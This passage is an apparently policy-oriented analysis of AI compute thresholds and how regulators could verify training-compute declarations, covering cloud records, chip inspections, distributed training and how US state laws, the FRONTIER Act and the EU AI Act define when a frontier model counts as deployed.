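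Pistillo and Villalobos based the 15% figure on the smallest increase in training compute that would measurably reduce a model's loss. In the experiments they used, loss varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% reduction. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.05, the value in the earlier example of a scaling law, the same reduction would take about 1.5 times the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The 15% limit is a reasonable administrative line, but fine-tuning below it can still make a model more dangerous.

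The tenfold figure for learning from an existing model is also uncertain. Some of the evidence comes from comparing the sizes of teacher and student models, and some comes from reinforcement-learning agents. In one comparison of language models, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings. Their other remedy, which depends on the teacher's compute, is better because lowering a threshold tenfold on this evidence would bring in many weak models.

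New York's legislature adopted a version of that remedy in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A student model trained by a frontier teacher with 4 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $28 million at Clark's price, so the act would have covered it. The act would not have covered a small phone model distilled for $50,000. The minimum cost is a useful addition to Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, which would cover every student of a frontier teacher, however small.

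It is unclear whether New York's distillation clause survived the 2026 amendments, because they brought the act closer to SB 53, which has no such clause. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't include one either. If New York dropped its clause, the loophole for models distilled from an unreleased model exists there too.

Converting the computation used for each answer into training compute would be the hardest of the four remedies to apply. A customer may choose how long a model works on a question, so changing a setting could change the model's legal status. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) regards using more computation per answer as different in kind from the other three techniques because it needs no additional training. Ansari argues for separate controls on inference while keeping training thresholds as a first screen.

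### Testing for changed behaviour

A regulator could instead compare what the model does before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) develops such a test. The study was done for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

In their preferred method, testers score each version in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences. If the original scored 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the modified version scores 4, 4, 5 and 4, the total difference is 3. A regulator that had set the limit at 2.5 would treat the modified version as a new model. The advantage of adding up the differences is that a series of small improvements eventually reaches the limit, which might not happen if the regulator looked only at the largest single difference.

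The other method compares the two versions' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, including the probability each version assigns to every option. The resulting score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The two methods can give different results, because two versions with identical ability scores may get different questions wrong, and a version that improves only on the hardest questions may answer all the others as before.

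Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. For safety rules, this focus on breadth is also the method's main weakness. A company could fine-tune a model on methods for making pathogens, or train it to stop refusing criminal requests, and barely change its scores in four broad areas. The researchers suggest also measuring a model's tendencies, but leave that for later work. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk would need to compare the original and modified models' answers in the specific fields that worry it.

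A behavioural test would treat the original provider and a downstream modifier alike, unlike the one-third rule. It also would not count changes that use a lot of computation to little effect. But as with other capability tests, a company would get the result only after modifying the model, and would have to pay for the testing. To reduce that burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to find out whether the cost, compute or data used in a common type of modification predicts the change in behaviour. They warn that a single compute threshold is unlikely to suit every technique, partly because some fine-tuning methods are much more efficient than others, and partly because removing a skill from a model is easier than adding one.

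The study sets no limits for its measures because such limits are described there as policy choices. Until someone runs those experiments, the Commission has little evidence that one third is a better fraction than one tenth or one half. It could keep the one-third rule as a first screen and add short tests for dangerous abilities when a company uses less compute than that threshold to modify a model with systemic risk.

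## How a declared compute figure can be checked

The one-third rule, like the thresholds described so far, depends on a figure that the developer calculates itself. A developer may understate the size of a training run or not declare the run. The regulator confirms a declared figure by comparing records, and it already knows which company to ask. Finding an undeclared run requires the regulator to look for large groups of chips and determine how their owners are using them.

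### Confirming a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare the two estimates described earlier, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the chips. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could halve one of them without arousing much suspicion. The comparison therefore exposes gross under-reporting, but not a small understatement that takes a model just below a threshold.

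Electricity use provides a third estimate. Under the EU AI Act, a provider's technical documentation must give the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt data centre with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the developer in the earlier example, which ran 40,000 chips for 65 days, would have used about 62 million kilowatt-hours. At about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour, the total is again 9 × 10^25. If the developer had declared 3 × 10^25, it would have to explain why it used three times as much electricity as the declared figure requires.

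All these figures come from the developer, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them would not reliably expose fraud. A dishonest company could make its false figures agree. The regulator therefore needs at least one record from somebody else.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to many developers and keep records for billing and maintenance. The records show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how they were connected. The regulator can use them to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. A customer that rented 5,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for 60 days cannot have performed more than 2.6 × 10^25 operations on them. At a typical 40% of peak speed, the total would be about 10^25.

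The cloud company's records give only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have spent some of the computing time on experiments or inference. The records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer work closely together or belong to the same group, as Google's do.

Cloud companies could narrow the estimate by classifying what customers' chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically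 tested such software against customers who try to mislead it.

A regulator can also test the finished model and use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. If a model declared at 10^24 operations performs like others of the same year at 10^26, the regulator has good reason to question the declared figure.

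A model may perform better than its declared compute would suggest because the developer found better algorithms or distilled it from a much larger model. Such performance can justify an inquiry, but it would be weak proof of a false declaration.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

If a developer has declared nothing, the regulator has no estimates to compare, but it can look for cloud customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. Banks already have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and a similar rule could require cloud companies to check who owns and runs a customer and why it wants the chips. Executive Order 14110 directed US cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce.

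According to Ansari, one proposal would have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a compute threshold. A company could do this without reading anyone's code. Using Clark's figures, the halfway warning for a threshold of 10^26 operations would come at about 17 million H100 chip-hours. Each company can count only the hours it sold, so someone would have to combine the totals for customers who use several. A developer that owns its chips would not appear in these records.

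Registers of large computing clusters cover owners as well as renters. The revoked executive order required companies to report the location and size of clusters above its speed threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could build a similar map from public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Regulators could also require chip sellers to disclose large sales. Under this proposal, they would use satellite images and other intelligence methods only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

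Public information is already enough to identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's search for large data centres located facilities containing only 15% of the chips. A regulator that can already contact a chip's owner would still need to know where the chip is to inspect it.

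Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The 10,000 H100s in a data centre of that size can complete a run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in about two weeks. Satellites are therefore much better suited to finding the largest runs than to enforcing that threshold.

Employees may know about a run that appears in no register, or about computation the company left out of a declared total. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 lets employees report concerns about catastrophic risks to the authorities without retaliation and requires large developers to provide anonymous internal channels. These protections cost little and may be the best chance of catching a company whose records are consistent but false, though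 a regulator cannot count on receiving a tip when it needs one.

Where the regulator already knows about a data centre, it can ask the operator to rule out an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". The operator proves what most of its chip time was used for and shows that too little remains for a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre can perform 4 × 10^26 operations a year. If the operator can prove that it used 3.5 × 10^26 of them for serving customers and declared training, the remaining 5 × 10^25 are too few for a run of 10^26. They would be enough for five runs at the European threshold of 10^25, so a lower threshold requires the operator to account for more of its chip time.

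### Shavit's chip logs and sampled checks

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for both declared and undeclared runs, intended to work even against a government that is trying to cheat. It has three parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps the copy. The chip records a hash, a short code calculated from those weights, so the developer cannot later substitute different ones.
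2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" for each model, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. For every hash, it must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors examine a random sample. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering.

Repeating the training that a transcript describes should expose a false transcript, but repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a method that takes less compute, in which the inspector repeats only a few chosen stretches of training. Each stretch starts from one saved version of the weights and should end at the next.

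Suppose a developer divides a run of 9 × 10^25 operations into 1,000 equal stretches. An inspector who repeats 30 of them would need 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.9 million at Clark's price. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the inspector would have a 96% chance of choosing at least one. The developer may not want to hand over its data and weights. Ansari notes that Shavit would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

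The number of chips to inspect depends mainly on what share of them took part in the run. In a simplified version of Shavit's formula, the number is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − x × r)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, x is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and r is the chance that a participating chip holds a log from the run. If chips save their weights once every ten days on average, r is about 95% for a 30-day run. To have a 90% chance of catching a run that used a tenth of the chips, inspectors would need to examine 24 of them, however many the owner has. If the run used only a hundredth of the chips, they would need to examine about 240.

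Large runs are therefore easier to catch. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s to catch runs of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and 771 to catch runs of about 10^25. Catching runs of about 10^25 anywhere in the world would require examining about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumed that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

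That estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide, about half the number Koopmanschap and Barten now give. The number of inspections grows roughly in line with the number of chips, so if the chips are as fast as Shavit assumed, the task would now need about 470 inspectors, which is still a modest number for a worldwide system.

A log saved before a run passes the threshold is not evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator enforcing a threshold of 10^26 could set the system to look for runs above 5 × 10^25, but it would then have to examine more chips.

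Shavit also acknowledged larger gaps. Many chips already sold lacked the security features that the system needs. Chips used for AI training can also run climate models, and there was no reliable way to tell the two uses apart, so some chips would have to be exempt. The system also cannot track copies of a finished model's weights.

### What is ready and what is not

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures for monitoring, checking and enforcing limits on AI computation. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no fundamental research. Measures that need research are plausible but have no working prototype. For speculative measures, there is no clear way to build them.

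| Measure | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Leave out chips that developers own |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Needs many staff and is not continuous |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Classifying what chips are doing | Deployable now with cooperative customers | Untested against deception |
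| Identifying cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can use several cloud companies |
| Chip registers | Near-term | Harder to enforce if more factories make advanced chips |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Existing counters are not secure against the chip's owner |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Needs research | The methods are immature |
| Secure areas on the chip that certify what it ran | Needs research | Current versions do not work across many chips |
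| Requiring several parties' digital signatures to start a run | Speculative | No prototype |

The most direct check of a compute figure would be to have the chip count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are accessible through the chip's own software. Ansari considers them adequate for cooperative companies under domestic law but the weakest of the available designs against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install in enough data centres. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the counters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

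Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring known data centres, which they consider technically feasible already. This is partly because they are concerned with international agreements and leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. They also rely on a drastic fallback, which is to switch off any chips whose use an inspector cannot establish. That might suit a treaty against catastrophic risks, but a regulator could hardly close a data centre over doubt about whether a model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

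They also think tracking new chips is feasible, because only a few companies make the essential parts. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

### Training spread across many sites

A register of large clusters is useful only if a large training run needs a large cluster. Chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them in one place with very fast connections. The executive order relied on this. Its reporting duty for clusters applied to single data centres with fast internal networks, as the lawyer Zach Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

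Newer training methods need much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training a model of that size on 10^13 tokens would take 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. There is little evidence yet that these methods would work well for a run of 10^26 operations, but legislators should not assume they never will.

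If such methods improve, several sites that are each too small to appear in a register could together train a model above the threshold. Each site's power consumption would stand out less, and each cloud company would have records of only part of the run. Ansari notes that software for classifying chip activity also becomes less accurate when several cloud companies share the work. A company might use several sites without any bad intentions, because no single one has enough electricity.

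*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller clusters. They could also ask internet companies to watch for data traffic typical of distributed training, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett warns that monitoring smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive, and that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

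For domestic law, a simpler measure is to count computing power by owner or customer instead of by building. Harned points out that California's vetoed SB 1047 used the executive order's speed figures but did not require them to be met within a single data centre. A distributed run causes no special difficulty if the developer declares it honestly, because the developer can list the chips and hours at each site and add them up.

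### What regulators can demand today

Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm a total or check whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The American reporting duty ended with the executive order, and the British system is voluntary.

The EU has the strongest powers to obtain documents. A provider that notifies the Commission under Article 52 must supply the information needed to show that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must also keep a record of the computation, training time and energy they used, and hand it over on request. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for further documents. The Commission can therefore carry out all the comparisons described above if it is willing to rely on the provider's own records.

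The Commission's power to obtain cloud companies' records is much less clear. Erben and colleagues consider the legal side more challenging than the technical side and do not identify a firm legal basis for requesting the records. Even with a legal basis, the Commission would need help from other governments, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support a declaration. A developer just below the threshold would have good reason to do this, but a developer trying to hide its true compute use would not.

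California has less to check because none of the six main duties under SB 53 listed in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) requires a developer to file a compute total. Developers do the calculation themselves and do not have to tell the state if the result is below 10^26. In October 2025, a month after the governor signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, could give only outside analysts' estimates of how many models exceeded the threshold.

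A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is less than 2% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which is roughly $70 million by Clark's figures. Damage to the company's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

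*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a longer study that Carnegie published in November 2026, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a system in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating and assessing AI. It also leaves open which companies the law should cover. The state will find that choice hard to enforce without a reliable compute figure from each developer.

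### What the new audits would cover

California is already building part of what Carnegie recommends. SB 813, signed in 2026, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence. The governor's recommendations, released on 18 November and not yet law, go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

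iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) summarises the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI each sent the governor in October. OpenAI would separate technical assessments of the evidence that a model is safe from a yearly audit of whether the company has met its legal duties and followed its own published rules. Anthropic would give independent assessors access to its most capable models and to internal information, and pay them through a state-run fund rather than directly.

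OpenAI's yearly compliance audit is the most natural place to check a compute total, because the total determines which legal duties apply. The check should also be one of the easier parts of the audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits in one set of federal proposals rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. That is a serious problem for an auditor who has to judge the chance of losing control of a model, but an auditor checking a compute total needs only the chip records, electricity bills, training logs and a list of what the developer left out of the total.

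The more serious gap is that the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations would also escape the audit that might have found the mistake. Legislators could require a short signed statement, with supporting calculations, from any developer whose largest model exceeds half the threshold, and let the regulator audit a few of them each year. This would still miss a company that files nothing, but each statement would contain a specific claim that whistleblowers or cloud records could contradict.

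California's recommendations would also let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, as Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Chip records and electricity bills can show how much computation a company used, but not whether it was used to answer customers or to do AI research. To enforce the cap, an auditor would need the company's internal records of what each group of chips was doing.

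## When a model counts as released to others

Even when a model is above the compute threshold, many of the developer's duties begin only when it releases the model. The American laws and the EU AI Act define release differently.

| Term | Law or bill | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
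| Deploy | Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Access mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Deploy | FRONTIER Act | The same, in interstate or foreign commerce | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
| Making available on the market | EU AI Act | Supplying a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, paid or free | Supply outside any commercial activity |
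| Placing on the market | EU AI Act | Making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time | Later supply of the same model |
| Putting into service | EU AI Act | Supplying an AI system in the Union for first use by its user, or for the supplier's own use | Models that are not part of a system |

The American definitions set no minimum number of users and do not mention payment, so a developer that gives one customer free access for ordinary work has deployed the model.

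New York's legislature first passed a different definition. Under the 2025 bill published by the New York State Senate, a developer also deployed a model if it used the model itself or made it "foreseeably available" to others. The exception was also narrower and covered access only as "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as training and evaluation. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's wording.

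In the EU, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A hospital in Lyon that drafts discharge letters with a chatbot is a deployer, and the company that built the chatbot is a provider. If a hospital in Sacramento uses the same chatbot, only the developer has deployed anything under SB 53. American lawyers use the word both ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) uses "deploy" in roughly the European sense when it explains that companies that only "use, deploy, license, host" or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

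### What the developer must do on release

All four American texts require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Under the three state laws, the basic report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can include all this in a longer document, such as the "system card" many companies already publish with a new model.

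In New York, the penalty for failing to publish is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximums were ten times higher before the amendment. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must publish a report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation by any frontier developer. It would count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that published a report 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million.

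The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so that duty apparently begins the same day. A large developer's report must summarise assessments carried out under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This gap should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

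Some duties apply before release. Under New York's and Illinois's laws and the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first filing a statement of its ownership and contact details. Developers must also report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model. In the EU, most of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, although the notice to the Commission can be due months earlier.

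### Selected partners

Developers sometimes offer a new model to a few organisations first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If a developer gives 50 companies access to a frontier model so they can find flaws in their own software, the developer has deployed the model, because the companies are third parties using it for their own work. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report.

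The report may be out of date by the time the public can use the model. If the developer opens the unchanged model to everyone six months later, it can argue that the model is neither new nor modified. On that reading, the state laws would require no second report, even if the first was based on 50 trusted users and the model now has 50 million. The FRONTIER Act might require one, because its test for "substantial modification" includes changes in how a developer deploys a model.

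A developer may also have reason not to publish a report during a preview. If it is helping a bank repair flaws in its systems, for example, it may not want to announce that a model able to find such flaws exists. The state laws let the developer redact sensitive details but not postpone the report. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would allow a delay if the deployment is under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment began, and publish it when it first deployed the model without those obligations. State legislatures could usefully copy this provision, because it gives the regulator the report on time and still requires the developer to publish it later.

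Under EU law, the partners' location matters. A preview offered only to companies in the United States, for use there, does not place the model on the EU market. Adding a German company that uses the model in Germany probably does, even if the company pays nothing, as long as the developer is acting commercially.

### Testers who also get useful work done

The evaluation exception is necessary because a developer cannot report the results of outside tests if it has to publish the report before the tests begin. The exception is hard to apply because a good test often resembles ordinary use.

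Suppose a developer pays a security laboratory to attack its model for a month, and the laboratory keeps a few useful scripts that the model wrote. The main purpose is still evaluation, so the developer has not deployed the model. Suppose instead that the developer gives an insurance company access for six weeks, and 400 employees use the model to process claims. The exception should not apply, even though the company sends back two pages of comments.

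A harder case is a software company that spends 60% of its sessions on the developer's test tasks and 40% on its own products. The word "primary" seems to allow this much private use. Because "primary" describes the developer's purpose in making the model available, a court would probably look at the contract, who pays whom and what results the tester has to return. New York's earlier wording would have been stricter, since the 40% was not reasonably necessary for the evaluation.

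A developer could exploit the exception by calling a large trial an evaluation. If 20,000 customers use a "test version" for a year, the developer will learn something from them, but it would learn something from any customers. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the exception to, say, 1,000 people and 90 days unless the regulator agrees to more. Genuine tests for dangerous abilities would rarely need more.

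Illinois's exception also covers "researching" the model. A university that spends a year studying how a model reaches its answers would clearly qualify, even if the developer has no plans to use the findings. The model has to be the subject of the research, so a chemist who uses it to research catalysts would not qualify.

The EU AI Act addresses testing in Article 2, separately from its definitions. The article exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The insurance company would therefore find it hard to argue that its six weeks of claims were exempt testing.

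### Affiliates and contractors

None of the American texts defines "third party". SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company under common control with another, but uses the term to add up revenue, not to define deployment. It is therefore unclear whether a developer deploys a model by sharing it with a sister company, even one with 60,000 employees.

The better reading is that a developer releases a model to a third party when it shares the model with a sister company. The sister company is a separate legal person, and the legislature expressly grouped affiliates together where it wanted to. This reading does little harm, because the exception for development and evaluation covers a subsidiary that helps build or test the model. If affiliates were not third parties, a large conglomerate could use a model throughout its businesses without publishing a report.

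The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary", whereas California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal bill would leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which the sponsors can hardly have intended. The definition matters most for the bill's size tests, but it would also be a poor basis for deciding who is a third party.

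It can also be unclear whether contractors count as third parties. A contractor who rates the model's answers is helping to develop it, so their access is exempt. If another contractor uses the model to write the developer's payroll software, the developer has literally made it available to a third party for use, although an employee could do the same work without triggering any duty. A cloud company that stores the weights and runs the model also has a copy, but only to serve the developer. Legislators could settle these cases by excluding from the definition of a third party anyone who works solely on the developer's behalf and under its instructions. A cloud company that sold access to its own customers would still count as a third party.

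### Models offered only inside a product

A developer that puts a frontier model into a search engine or messaging app without offering the model separately could argue that it has made only the product available. This argument is weak when users type questions and the model answers them, because they are plainly using the model. It is stronger when the model works in the background, for example by deciding which customers get a refund. Those customers receive a decision but have no access to the model, so the arrangement looks more like internal use.

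Recital 97 of the EU AI Act expressly treats a provider's own model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system that it makes available or puts into service. American legislators could add a similar sentence, which would cover the search engine, but the refund decisions would still need the rules for internal use.

A travel agency that builds a booking assistant on somebody else's model has no duties as a frontier developer. The model's developer deployed the model when it gave the agency access.

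### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of deployment, since anyone who downloads them can use, modify and copy the model. The state laws require the same report for published weights as for access through an API, and allow the developer to publish the report and the weights at the same time. Simultaneous release is acceptable for an API, because the developer can withdraw the model if a reader finds a serious mistake in the risk assessment. The developer can't withdraw published weights, so the report should come out at least a few weeks before them.

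A developer might argue that Illinois's research exception covers an openly released model because it published the model mainly so that people could research it. It might use wording like that in Meta's published safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines an open release as releasing weights "for open research and/or development", though Meta did not write that definition with Illinois in mind. A court would probably reject the argument if anyone could also use the model for other purposes. Limiting the exception to named organisations would remove the doubt.

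A developer whose weights are stolen has not deployed the model, because it did not make the weights available to the thief. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws instead treat theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group stole a frontier model and used it to attack a hospital six months later, the theft would not be reportable under this provision until somebody was killed or injured.

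The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement and normally give the developer 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. This is much better suited to theft, because the authorities may still be able to find the thief or warn likely victims. But the bill covers any unauthorised access, so an employee who opened the wrong folder could trigger a report. Congress could exclude access by the developer's own staff when no copy has left the company and nobody has altered the weights.

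Weights left on an unprotected server by mistake fall between publication and theft. Under New York's earlier phrase "foreseeably available", this might have counted as deployment. Under the current wording, the developer could argue that it never meant to make the model available.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can make a developer end hosted access, in which customers use a model on computers the developer controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, and Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight.

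The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company that already had such controls might have kept the models available to American users.

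Anthropic and the officials disagreed about whether the order was justified. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare* gives the officials' side, including Sacks's account that they issued the order only after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. Six days later, Politico reported that the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for judging such risks.

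Whoever was right, the order ended access to a commercial model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. It worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. If the company had published them, it could have removed its download page, but every existing copy would have continued to work. Withdrawing a hosted model also has limits, since customers keep the code and other answers they have already received.

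The export order also defined access differently from the AI laws, because it applied by nationality regardless of employer and so covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under SB 53, an employee who uses the model at work is not naturally a third party, so giving her access does not count as deploying the model.

The American texts do not specify when deployment ends, yet Illinois requires a large developer to keep its audit reports for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. If a developer offered its only frontier model solely as a hosted service and withdrew it in June 2028, it could discard the reports in June 2033. If it had published the weights, people could go on using them indefinitely, and the developer might have to keep the reports forever. A fixed period after the developer last supplied the model would be easier to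 apply.

### Grades of release

Meta's framework, in the version of April 2026, divides deployment into five grades instead of asking only whether it has happened.

| Grade | Who gets access | What Meta undertakes to report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta's own personnel | Regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities where appropriate |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outsiders | No separate report |
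| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of a product's users | Findings included in the report on the later release |
| Closed release | Users of Meta's products generally, without the weights | A published "preparedness report" on risks and safeguards |
| Open release | Outsiders who receive the weights | A preparedness report, with an update if the model was previously closed |

Meta also does a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier models. The type of deployment affects which attackers testers consider. For a closed deployment, they consider attackers who can only send requests to the model. They add attackers who train the model further if it is released openly or offered through a service that lets customers fine-tune it.

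These grades do not match the legal definitions. If Meta gave a frontier model to vetted companies for ordinary work, SB 53 would require a transparency report at once, although the framework includes no commitment to publish one at that stage. Controlled deployment is less clear. A service with two billion users might try a new model on 1% of them, or 20 million people. This should count as deployment, even though the company could call it an evaluation, because most of those people would just be using the product. The framework allows for extra reports where regulation requires them.

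On Meta's scale, a limited deployment could also mean either that 20 companies have access through an API or that they hold copies of the weights. Meta could quickly cut off API access, but it would have to rely on the companies to delete their copies of the weights. An API sold to outside businesses doesn't fit neatly into any grade, because closed release refers to Meta's own products.

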